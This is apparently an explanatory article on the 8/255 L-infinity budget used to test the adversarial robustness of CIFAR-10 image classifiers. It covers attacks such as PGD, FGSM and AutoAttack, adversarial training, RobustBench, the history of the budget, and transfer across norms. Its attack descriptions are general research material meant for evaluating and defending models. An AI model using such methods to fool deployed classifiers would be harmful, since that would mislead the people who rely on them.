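# The 8/255 L-infinity budget as the standard test of adversarial robustness

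## What the 8/255 test measures

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are programs, now usually neural networks, that name the object in a picture. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives an example in which a network labels a picture "panda" but mislabels an altered copy that looks identical to a person. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the effect in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for a change that would maximise a network's prediction error and found one that people could hardly see. The same altered image could also fool a second network trained on different pictures.

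Many researchers have since proposed defences, and they needed a way to compare them. In the usual test, an attacker can change every colour value in pictures from the CIFAR-10 dataset by at most 8 steps out of 255, and the score is the number of pictures that the classifier still labels correctly.

### The images and the allowed changes

Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Researchers train on 50,000 of them and test on the other 10,000. Each photograph is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Every value is a whole number from 0 to 255. Programs usually divide the values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1, and a change of 8 then becomes 8/255, about 0.031.

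A threat model is the set of changes an attacker may make to an input. Researchers usually specify it with a norm, which measures the size of a change, and a budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest size allowed. Suppose an attacker changes two of an input's 3,072 values, raising one by 3 steps and lowering the other by 4. The L-infinity norm of this change is the largest single change, 4. The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, √(3² + 4²) = 5. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, 7, and the L0 norm is the number of changed values, 2.

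The 8/255 test uses L-infinity, so each color value can change by up to 8, however much the others change. In a pixel with red 120, green 251 and blue 3, the attacker may set red anywhere from 112 to 128, green from 243 to 255, where the scale ends, and blue from 0 to 11. The attacker can change all 3,072 values in the picture at once. If no value is closer than 8 to either end of the scale, each has 17 possible settings, which gives 17 to the power 3,072 possible pictures, a number with 3,780 digits.

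*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation of why such small changes can matter. It starts with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who knows the weights raises every value with a positive weight by ε and lowers every value with a negative weight by ε. Each change then pushes the total in the same direction, and the total moves by ε × m × n, where n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight. For a CIFAR-10 picture at 8/255, this is about 96 times m. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and if the weights were equal in size, they would typically move the total by less than 2 times m. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same attack to work.

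### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier gets right whatever the attacker does within the threat model. With N test pictures $x_i$, correct labels $y_i$ and a classifier $f$ that returns a label:

$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{\,f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

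Here δ is the change, the subscript p indicates the norm, and **1** equals 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. The altered picture must also stay on the 0-to-255 scale. If even one of those 17^3,072 pictures gets a wrong label, the model gets no credit for the original.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) defines the same quantity as the number of pictures for which the smallest change that produces a wrong label is larger than the budget ε. At ε = 0, this count gives the accuracy on unaltered pictures, usually called clean accuracy. The count never rises as ε grows, and plotting it against ε gives a robustness curve, with a separate curve for each norm. The 8/255 test measures the point at ε = 8/255 on the L-infinity curve.

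The definition also assumes that the attacker knows the model completely, which is called the white-box setting. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the public leaderboard of defended models, uses this setting. Robust accuracy therefore differs from accuracy on blurred or noisy pictures, which testers average over many kinds of damage without an attacker choosing the worst one.

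### Projected gradient descent

Nobody can try every allowed picture, and computing exact robust accuracy under an Lp norm is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, as Croce and colleagues note. Testers instead search for a change that makes the network misclassify the picture. The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made central to both attack and defence.

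PGD relies on the loss, the number that training tries to make small. The loss is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. In training, a program computes how the loss responds to each of the network's weights and adjusts the weights to lower it. An attacker holds the weights fixed, computes how the loss responds to each colour value of the picture, and adjusts the picture to raise it. Under L-infinity the procedure runs as follows:

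1. Start from the original picture plus a random change within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to all 3,072 values, that is, the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each value changes.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α in whichever direction raises the loss. Only the sign of the gradient matters here.
4. Project: if a value has strayed more than 8 from its original, or off the 0-to-255 scale, set it back to the nearest permitted value.
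5. Return to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, one round is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

where θ stands for the network's weights and L for the loss. (The method climbs, despite the word "descent" in its name.) Take the red value of 120 again, with a random start at 117, a step of 2, and a gradient that happens to point upward every time. The value goes to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127. The next step would reach 129, so the projection sets it to 128, and there it stays.

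The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, an older attack that needs less computation, takes a single step of the full size ε, so a pixel value of 120 becomes 112 or 128. It works well only if the loss is nearly linear across the allowed region. For L2, PGD follows the gradient rather than its sign, and the projection shrinks the whole change when its length exceeds the budget.

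This kind of search might get stuck on a poor answer. To see how often that happens, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

### Adversarial training

The most durable defence builds the attack into the training. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a min-max problem:

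$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big(\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big)$$

In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the allowed change to a picture that raises the loss most. The trainer then chooses weights that keep the average loss under these attacks low, which is the outer minimum (𝔼 denotes an average over pictures and labels). In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each picture in a batch against the current network, then updates the weights on the altered pictures with their correct labels. Each new batch needs fresh attacks because the network has changed. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, implies that updating at the worst-case picture lowers the worst-case loss. Its assumptions do not quite hold for neural networks, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, so the main support for the method is that the loss on attacked pictures kept falling in the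 experiments.

The robustness a network gains from adversarial training depends heavily on the attack used in training. When Mądry and colleagues trained with one-step attacks at large budgets, the networks learned to handle only the narrow set of images those attacks produced and had no resistance to PGD. Training with random noise also gives little protection. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues measured an error rate of 89.4% on attacked images for an ordinary network. Training with random noise of the same maximum size as the attack gave an error rate of 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise, while training on attacked images reduced it to 17.9%.

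Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 using seven PGD steps of size 2 and a budget of 8. It labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same kind of network with ordinary training. The same adversarially trained network's accuracy fell as the search for adversarial examples improved, from 56.1% under the one-step attack to 50.0% with seven PGD steps and 45.8% with twenty.

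### AutoAttack, and why the number is an upper bound

Those falling figures show the basic weakness of testing by attack. A successful attack proves that the classifier fails on the altered picture, but the search may miss other harmful changes. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and a weak or badly tuned attack makes the defence look more robust than it is.

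To limit the scope for lazy testing, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, assembled AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks with nothing for the user to tune:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the usual training loss (cross-entropy), with a step size that halves automatically when progress stalls.
- Targeted APGD-DLR runs the same search with a loss that does not change when someone rescales the network's outputs, and aims at nine wrong classes in turn (on CIFAR-10, all of them).
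- Targeted FAB, a version of the attack from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), looks for the smallest change that reaches a chosen wrong class, and that change counts if it fits the budget.
- Square Attack, from Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, uses no gradients and tries square-shaped changes at random positions.

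Each of the four attacks runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. On the CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group, Croce and Hein measured robust accuracy of 44.75%, 44.28%, 44.75% and 53.10% when they ran the attacks separately. Together, the attacks lowered it to 44.04%, slightly below the 44.28% from the strongest single attack, because different attacks break different images. The robust accuracy previously reported for that model was 47.04%.

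AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one of 49 models, and the drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them. One CIFAR-10 defence fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%. Relying on a single attack can be misleading, because another defence classified 89.48% of the test images correctly under APGD-CE but none under targeted APGD-DLR.

AutoAttack's figure is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Scionis and colleagues built larger ensembles of attacks, in which extra computation can only lower the estimate, and compared them with AutoAttack on 13 models set aside for testing. Under L-infinity, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average. Under L2, the new ensembles found robust accuracies 1.5 points lower on average, and on one model for ImageNet (a dataset of larger photographs) the figure dropped from 20.3% to 15.5%. AutoAttack's bound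 therefore seems tightest under L-infinity, where researchers have used it most, and anyone comparing norms should allow for somewhat larger overestimates under the others. Certification methods give lower bounds by proving that no allowed change can alter a label, but Croce and colleagues found that these bounds often understate robustness by a wide margin.

### Level, order and gain

Adversarial training at 8/255 trains a network against the same set of changes that the test allows. The resulting robustness may or may not carry over to another threat model, and people who say that robustness "transfers" can mean three different things. All three differ from the transfer of attacks, in which an image made to fool one network also fools another, as in the experiment of Szegedy and colleagues.

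Level means how high robust accuracy remains under the other threat model. An undefended model provides the lower reference point. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked an ordinary network with one gradient step, at a budget of 0.1 on rescaled pixels, and it classified under 13% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. Stronger attacks reduce the accuracy of such networks to roughly zero. A model trained for the other threat model shows how high robust accuracy could have been. A robust accuracy of 40% is good if that model scores 45%, but poor if it scores 80%.

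Order concerns whether the models that lead at 8/255 also lead under other threat models. An undefended model ranks last nearly everywhere, so including it makes any two rankings look more alike than they are. The agreement that matters is among defended models. Including a model specialized for another threat model can reveal where rankings differ. If it trails at 8/255 but leads under that other threat model, someone choosing from the 8/255 ranking would pass over the best model for the job.

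Gain measures how much an improvement at 8/255 also helps under the other threat model, such as how many points a new method adds there if it adds 10 at 8/255. The difference in score between an undefended model and a basic defended one shows the effect of adversarial training itself. A later refinement may add nothing further, even where adversarial training helped a lot. The specialist's score shows how much room for improvement there was.

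The invented figures below show how one sense can apply without another. "Improved" is the basic model with a better training method, and "Rival" is an unrelated design. For each of three other threat models, the last row gives the score of a model trained for it.

| Model | 8/255 | Threat model A | Threat model B | Threat model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Basic | 50 | 62 | 4 | 20 |
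| Improved | 60 | 62 | 8 | 30 |
| Rival | 65 | 58 | 10 | 25 |
| Specialist | – | 70 | 55 | 60 |

Under A, the level is good, since every defended model scores within 12 points of the specialist. But Improved scores the same as Basic, so the gain disappears, and Rival drops from first to last among the three. Under B, the order is unchanged and would give a perfect rank correlation, but all three models are close to useless. Under C, the method behind Improved still adds its full 10 points, but the level is mediocre and the leader changes.

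Results for real models are also mixed. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under several norms. At 8/255, an L-infinity model by Engstrom scored 51.0% and a stronger one by Wang scored 67.8%, a gap of 16.8 points. Under L2 with a budget of 0.5, the same models scored 59.3% and 71.1%, which narrowed the gap to 11.8 points and put Wang's model about level with one that Engstrom had trained for L2 (70.3%). Under L1 with a budget of 12, the two L-infinity models scored 4.7% and 11.3%. Engstrom's L2 model scored 26.2% under L1, though it scored only 29.6% at 8/255, and a model trained for L1 scored 52.0%.

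Under L1, robust accuracy more than doubled, a larger relative improvement than at 8/255. But this closed only 6.6 points of the 47.3-point gap between Engstrom's L-infinity model and the L1 specialist. Points are probably the better measure of how much of the gain survived, because even a small gain produces a large ratio when the starting figure is close to zero.

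## How one norm and one budget became the default

The 8/255 test combines two choices that researchers made at different times, the L-infinity norm and a budget of 8/255. They chose the norm in 2014 and gave an argument for it. The budget first appeared as one of several in 2016, and in 2017 an influential CIFAR-10 experiment used it alone. The best-known papers that spread its use give no measurement showing that 8/255 is the right budget.

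### The argument for L-infinity

Goodfellow and colleagues started from the way computers store pictures. An ordinary image file discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the range of pixel values. If every value in a picture changes by less than that, a classifier has no good reason to change its answer. This condition is an L-infinity limit, which restricts how much each value can change but not how many values can change.

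The L-infinity norm was also convenient. The fast gradient sign method needs only one gradient computation, and Croce and Hein note that the projection step in PGD has an exact formula under both L-infinity and L2, the two norms that dominate later work.

But the storage argument supports only a tiny budget. On ImageNet, Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.007, which matched the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after their network had rescaled the pixels. A change of 8 steps is far above that limit, and an 8-bit image file can record it.

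"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" introduced the L-infinity norm, but its case for the norm did not settle how large the budget should be. On MNIST, the paper allowed changes of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, on the grounds that nearly every pixel is either ink or blank paper and that people can read the altered digits without difficulty. On CIFAR-10, it used 0.1, after rescaling the pixels to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, and did not explain the figure.

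Other researchers soon described the budget in terms of human sight. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, wrote that the fast gradient sign method uses an ε "sufficiently small so as to be undetectable". Unlike the storage standard, this one requires evidence about what people can see.

### Where the number 8 came from

Counting the budget in pixel steps goes back at least to Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio's *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). They wanted to know whether adversarial pictures still fool a classifier after someone prints and photographs them. Before printing anything, they attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, on 50,000 pictures with budgets from 2 to 128 steps.

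The one-step attack cut accuracy by about half even at the smallest budget. Accuracy then stayed roughly level up to a budget of 32/255 and fell almost to zero at 128/255, where people could not recognise the pictures either. Kurakin and colleagues capped the budget at 16/255 for the rest of the work because people would see such changes as slight noise, if they noticed them at all, and the attacks already caused plenty of errors within that limit.

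The researchers based their remark about slight noise on their own judgement, without running a viewing experiment. The remark also concerned ImageNet's larger photographs, and it applied to budgets of up to 16 without singling out 8.

The number 8 appears in their next paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio applied adversarial training to ImageNet and tested the results at budgets of 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, doubling each time up to the earlier ceiling of 16/255. They credited the L-infinity limit to the 2014 paper.

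They also advised against training at a single budget, because a network trained with a fixed ε became robust only to that value. Instead, they recommended drawing a new ε at random between 0 and 16 for each picture. The finding seems odd at first, because a model that withstands every change of up to 8 steps must also withstand every change of up to 4.

The likely explanation is that the network had not become robust in that sense. Kurakin and colleagues trained it on one-step attacks, which can leave a network with no resistance to stronger attacks, as Mądry's group also found. Even when trained with random budgets, the network scored 74.5% at a budget of 8/255 against the one-step attack used in training, but only 3.0% against a version of that attack with many small steps.

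In 2017 the same three researchers helped run a competition at NIPS, a large machine-learning conference, that drew 107 defence entries and 156 attack entries. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) reports that the organisers split the pictures into batches of 100 and gave each batch a budget drawn at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 steps. They told the attacking program the budget and trimmed any change that exceeded it. The paper does not explain why they chose those four values.

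The competition could have set a precedent for testing at several budgets. Unlike the later standard, it ranked defences by their average accuracy over all the attacks. The winner averaged 95.3% but scored only 11.8% against the attack that reduced its accuracy most. The entry with the best worst-case score, 53.6%, finished in 24th place.

Kurakin and colleagues warned in the same account that adversarial training tends to overfit the set of changes used to produce the training pictures. They wrote that a model that resists small changes to every pixel may fail when someone alters the background heavily, even if the new picture is no harder for a person to recognise.

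### The 2017 model and the public challenge

Mądry and colleagues published their work in June 2017, a month after the organisers announced the NIPS competition. They trained and tested their main CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8 but gave no reason for the number in the main text. They cited *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* and used the same 0-to-255 scale, so 8 may well have come from that paper's list of budgets, though they did not say so.

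They were more explicit about the norm. They wrote that the set of allowed changes should capture which pictures look alike to people. They adopted L-infinity as a "natural notion" that others had already studied, citing the 2014 paper, and called better measures of perceptual similarity an important direction for future research.

They also pointed out an upper limit on any sensible budget. An attacker who can change every value by more than half the range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, and no classifier could name the object in it. Together with the storage argument, this leaves any budget from 1 to 127 steps possible.

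The 8/255 budget may have lasted partly because it separated adversarially trained networks from ordinary ones while leaving room for improvement, which makes a test more attractive to people developing new methods. An ordinary network gets almost nothing right at this budget, while the adversarially trained one scored 45.8% against the strongest PGD attack in the paper. Mądry and colleagues considered that result significant but "still far from satisfactory". On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, their network already scored more than 89%, so later methods had much less room to improve. These scores are not evidence that 8/255 is a realistic limit on an attacker.

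The group also invited other researchers to attack its models. To qualify for the *cifar10 challenge* leaderboard, an attack had to change each pixel by no more than 8.0 on a 0-to-255 scale. The organisers released the training code, initially kept the network's weights secret, and filled the leaderboard with standard attacks dated 10 December 2017. A sister contest, *mnist challenge*, had opened its leaderboard a month earlier with the MNIST budget of 0.3.

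One of the opening entries, 47.04%, became a reference figure. In 2019 researchers quoted it as the accuracy to beat, and in 2020 Croce and Hein listed it as the model's reported accuracy. A defence tested at 6 or 10 steps would have had no such figure for comparison.

### How re-testing reinforced the budget

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018. Six of them used CIFAR-10. Five of those six, one from Mądry's group and four from other groups, had an L-infinity budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). The sixth had a budget of 0.015.

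Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences, each at the budget its designers had claimed. They explained that an attacker can often fool a defence with an invisible change outside the claimed threat model, but that this would not disprove the original claim. Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients, which hid the direction that gradient attacks follow without removing the harmful changes. The new attacks broke six of these seven completely and one partially. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), Mądry's network kept 47% accuracy, and the other four defences kept between 0% and 9% when used on their own.

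This was the right way to check the claims, but it also strengthened the convention. Anyone who wants to refute a result at 8/255 has to attack at 8/255, and each attack gives later researchers another number to compare with theirs. The defence that survived best was trained for this norm and budget. Athalye and colleagues cited earlier work to caution that training only on L-infinity attacks gives limited robustness under other measures, but they did not test this themselves.

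Their figure of 0.031 is rounded. They equated it with 8/256, which is 0.03125, while 8/255 is about 0.03137. On the 0–255 pixel scale, 0.031 allows a change of 7.9, so an attacker who must save the image with whole-number pixel values can change each value by only 7. Research attacks usually work with fractional values, where the difference is about 1% of the budget. Croce and Hein still grouped the models tested at 8/255 separately from those tested at 0.031.

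The budget of 0.031 appears again in Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. Their training method, TRADES, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss on unaltered pictures. An attack looks for the allowed change that makes the network's outputs differ most from its outputs on the original, and the penalty grows with that difference:

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\Big(L(f(x),y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(f(x),f(x+\delta))\Big)$$

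β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets the weight of robustness relative to accuracy on unaltered pictures. In one experiment, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 91.3% to 81.7%.

For their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues used the same network design as Mądry's group and reported their results beside those of Athalye and colleagues. TRADES reached 56.61%, against 47.04% for Mądry's model. They kept the budget at 0.031 because the two numbers would not have been comparable under different budgets, and they gave no other reason for the choice.

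The published reasons changed over time. The 2014 paper justified the norm with a fact about image storage, one of the 2016 papers described 16 steps as looking like slight noise on ImageNet, and by 2018 researchers used 8 on CIFAR-10 because the results they wanted to check or beat had used it. No one in this line of work reported showing people CIFAR-10 pictures at several budgets and choosing 8 from their answers. A budget of 8 may still be reasonable, but its popularity is not evidence of that.

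Robustness could also be scored without a fixed budget. The NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge scored each defence by the smallest change, measured in L2, that made it fail, so no one had to choose an ε. Zhang and colleagues won with a version of TRADES, from a field of about 2,000 submissions, and beat the runner-up's average distance by 11.41%. However, when Croce and Hein re-tested TRADES on CIFAR-10, they used the fixed budget of 0.031.

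### AutoAttack and RobustBench

By 2020, L-infinity was much more common than L2 among defences. Of the 49 deterministic models in Croce and Hein's re-test (those that always give the same answer to the same image), 43 were trained for L-infinity robustness and 6 for L2. Their main results include 28 CIFAR-10 models under L-infinity, all at 8/255 or 0.031, and 5 under L2, all at 0.5. Croce and Hein tested each model at the budget its designers had chosen, but they also proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence, and running it requires choosing a budget.

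RobustBench then made the budgets part of a public leaderboard. Croce and colleagues set 8/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2 on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and 4/255 for L-infinity on ImageNet. Their example of a complete test is one line of code that specifies the model, dataset and norm but not the budget, so the user gets the standard budget by default.

Croce and colleagues wrote that they rely on thresholds "established in the literature", chosen so that the true label should stay the same for every allowed change. This requirement is sensible, because a classifier should not be penalized for missing an object that the altered image no longer shows. The justification was also new. The earlier papers that the 8/255 budget came from did not report checking whether changes of that size preserve the true label, and Croce and colleagues present label preservation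 as the purpose of the thresholds without claiming to have tested it.

RobustBench restricts which defences can enter. A model must have gradients that are generally not zero, which excludes defences that round their inputs so coarsely that gradient attacks have no usable gradient. It must be deterministic, because robust accuracy has to be defined differently when a model's answers vary from run to run. It also may not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies a picture, since this makes gradients very difficult or slow to compute.

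Defences of these kinds had often seemed strong only because standard attacks failed to work on them. The rules also exclude sound but unusual defences, and Croce and colleagues acknowledged that this could bias the leaderboard. They preferred reliable scores to accepting every kind of defence, but said they would relax the rules if someone found a standard way to test the excluded designs.

RobustBench tests models under the threat models used to train them. Croce and colleagues presented this as an advantage, and they endorsed a criticism of an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, for testing models under threat models other than their own. They are right if the aim is to find out which training method does its stated job best. But a high position on the L-infinity leaderboard is then not direct evidence of robustness to L2 changes or any other kind. Croce and colleagues also called robustness to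 small Lp changes necessary but not sufficient, and acknowledged that critics had attacked it as a goal.

### What a shared setting made possible

The clearest gain is that inflated claims are now caught quickly. A 2020 defence by Zhang and Xu had a reported robust accuracy of 68.7% at 8/255, more than 20 points above the reported figure for Mądry's model. When Croce and Hein re-tested both with AutoAttack, Zhang and Xu's defence scored 36.45% and Mądry's scored 44.04%. Readers could see that the newer defence was worse than the one from three years earlier only because both models faced the same attacks at the same budget. Croce and Hein found that several other defences reported to have record robustness also scored below Mądry's.

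Croce and colleagues counted more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, far more than anyone could check individually, so researchers had good reason to want a way to filter them. Croce's team re-runs each evaluation instead of accepting the figure reported by the defense's designers. AutoAttack also flags its own results when they may be unreliable, and outsiders can submit stronger attacks.

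RobustBench also made the models reusable. Before it, people who invented a new L-infinity attack usually tried it on the public models from Mądry's group and from TRADES. Two models per dataset are too few to judge an attack well, and Croce and colleagues suspected that some attacks had already become too specialised to them. Their library offered more than 80 models through one interface. They also used it to study other properties and found, for instance, that robust models tend to be underconfident, meaning that they assign their answers lower probabilities than their accuracy warrants.

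The shared standard also helps researchers who doubt it. Someone who suspects that robustness at 8/255 gives little protection under another norm can download dozens of adversarially trained models and attack them instead of training their own. Much of the evidence against relying on a single number would have been harder to collect without that standard.

### The record since 2017

Mądry's model scores 44.0% under AutoAttack, and TRADES scores 53.1% at the almost identical budget of 0.031. The best model in Croce and Hein's 2020 comparison, by Carmon and colleagues, reached 59.5% with additional training data. On the RobustBench leaderboard, a model that Gowal and colleagues released in October 2020 scored 65.9%, and one from Rebuffi and colleagues took the lead in March 2021 with 66.6%.

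Progress then slowed, from a gain of more than 22 points in the first four years to about 7 in the next three. The best scores rose to 70.7% and then 71.1% in 2023, and a model from a 2024 study of how robustness grows with scale reached about 74%.

Better training methods account for only part of the increase. The leading model of 2021 used a very large network and extra training photographs. The best entry without extra photographs used synthetic images instead and scored 64.6%. RobustBench marks entries that use extra data because the data gives them a clear advantage in both clean and robust accuracy. Testing whether a new training method works requires comparing it with models of similar size and training data, and there may be none at the top of the table.

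A record accuracy that appears only in a paper by the model's designers is weaker evidence than a leaderboard entry, particularly when it leads by just a point or two. In 2020, AutoAttack lowered nearly every reported figure, including the one for TRADES by more than 3 points. For the 2021 leader, however, the designers' test was slightly harsher than the public one. RobustBench, which lists the AutoAttack result beside the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model, shows 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% under the stronger mix of attacks that the designers used.

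### Beyond CIFAR-10

Researchers often carry the budget over to a new dataset along with the rest of the training recipe. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. It uses a budget of 8/255 for all three, citing similar settings in four earlier papers.

TinyImageNet pictures in those experiments measure 64 × 64 pixels, so each has 12,288 colour values, four times as many as a CIFAR-10 picture. In the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, the same budget would let an attacker change the classifier's output four times as much, if the average size of the weights stayed the same. Networks for larger pictures may have smaller weights, so the real difference could be much less. The experiments use the CIFAR-10 budget for TinyImageNet, while RobustBench halves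 it for the larger ImageNet pictures, and no single rule seems to produce both numbers.

Researchers applied the convention to provable defences early, although proving robustness becomes harder as the budget grows. Zhang and colleagues included a provable defence by Wong and colleagues in their 2019 comparison at a budget of 0.031. It classified only 27.1% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and 23.5% under attack. It lost little accuracy under attack, but at the expense of most of its accuracy on unaltered pictures. Croce and Hein observed a year later that provable defences could not yet compete with adversarial training on datasets like CIFAR-10 at large budgets, and these defences would have compared better at a smaller standard budget.

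Researchers have since used 8/255 and nearby budgets for protective perturbations, which people add to their own pictures to stop AI systems from learning from them or editing them. The limit serves a different purpose there. The owner wants the picture to keep looking good, and a change of 8/255 may be too visible on a large portrait. Similar budgets also appear in attacks on vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question and reply in text. Those models receive much larger pictures than CIFAR-10's and can fail in many more ways than choosing the wrong one of ten labels, so scores at 8/255 on the two tasks are not comparable.

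## What theory says about carrying robustness from one threat model to another

If one threat model allows every change that a second one allows, a classifier that withstands the first also withstands the second. If the second allows changes that the first does not, a score under the first cannot establish robustness to those changes without an assumption about the classifier or the images.

### How the norm balls overlap

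The changes allowed by a given norm and budget form a "ball" around the original picture, though only the L2 ball is round. The L-infinity ball is a cube in 3,072 dimensions, and the L1 ball is a diamond whose corners are changes to a single value.

Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an L2 norm of √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74 and an L1 norm of 3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 96.4. The usual budgets for those norms are 0.5 and 12, so the 8/255 ball extends far outside the L2 and L1 balls, but it doesn't contain either of them. An L2 attacker with a budget of 0.5 can change a single value by about 127/255, and an L1 attacker with a budget of 12 can switch twelve values from one end of the scale to the other.

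For each of the three usual balls, the table gives the largest ball of each kind that fits inside it, which is the most robustness that geometry alone can guarantee.

| A classifier that withstands | also withstands L-infinity up to | L2 up to | L1 up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 8 steps | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| L2, 0.5 | 2.3 steps | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L1, 12 | just under 1 step | 0.217 | 12 |

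The guarantee in the first row is very weak, since an L2 budget of 0.031 is one sixteenth of the usual 0.5. Robustness to L2 changes of up to 1.74 would guarantee robustness to L-infinity changes of up to 8/255, but 1.74 is more than three times the usual L2 budget.

These figures are minimums, and a classifier may do much better. Engstrom's L-infinity model did so under L2, but it barely beat the minimum under L1. A linear classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose it gives equal weight to k of the 3,072 values, ignores the rest, and barely withstands L-infinity changes of 8/255 on some picture. An L2 attacker then needs a budget of (8/255) × √k to change its answer, and an L1 attacker needs (8/255) × k. With k = 300 these budgets are 0.54 and 9.4, so the classifier passes the usual L2 test on that picture but fails the usual L1 test. It fails both tests with k = 1 and passes both easily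 with k = 3,072.

For linear classifiers, transfer depends on how widely the classifier spreads its reliance over the picture. L-infinity training probably narrows that spread, which would hurt transfer. An L-infinity attacker can move a linear classifier's total by ε times the sum of the weights' magnitudes, so training against that attacker favours a small sum. Statisticians penalise the same sum when they want most weights to be zero. Neural networks are not linear, so this argument is only a plausible reason for the low L1 scores.

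Attacks under different norms also tend to find different adversarial examples. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, attacked ordinarily trained networks under L1 and L-infinity. At the budgets they used, none of the adversarial examples from either attack lay inside the other norm's ball.

### Why a small shift is a large change

Norms compare two pictures value by value, at fixed positions. Suppose a photograph 32 pixels wide shows a dark roof with colour values of 40 under a bright sky with values of 200, and the roofline is horizontal. Moving everything down by one pixel, which a person would hardly notice, replaces a row of roof with a row of sky and so changes 32 × 3 = 96 values by 160 steps each. The change has an L-infinity size of 160 steps, twenty times the budget. With values scaled to run from 0 to 1, its L2 size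 is 6.1 and its L1 size is 60.

Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, scaled, rotated and shifted every image in the CIFAR-10 test set and measured the L1, L2 and L-infinity distance between each original and its altered copy. No pair was close enough to count as an allowed change under the usual Lp threat models.

Enlarging the L-infinity ball to cover the shifted roofline would not help, because the required budget of 160 steps is more than half the range of the scale, enough to turn any picture a uniform grey. A score at 8/255 therefore does not guarantee robustness to shifts and rotations, and only direct tests can show whether any carries over.

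### When robustness to one attack rules out robustness to another

Missing guarantees are one problem. A worse possibility is that robustness under one norm makes robustness under another impossible, and Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that this happens in a simple artificial classification task. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features:

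$$x_0=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal{N}(y\eta,1),\qquad \eta=\frac{a}{\sqrt d}$$

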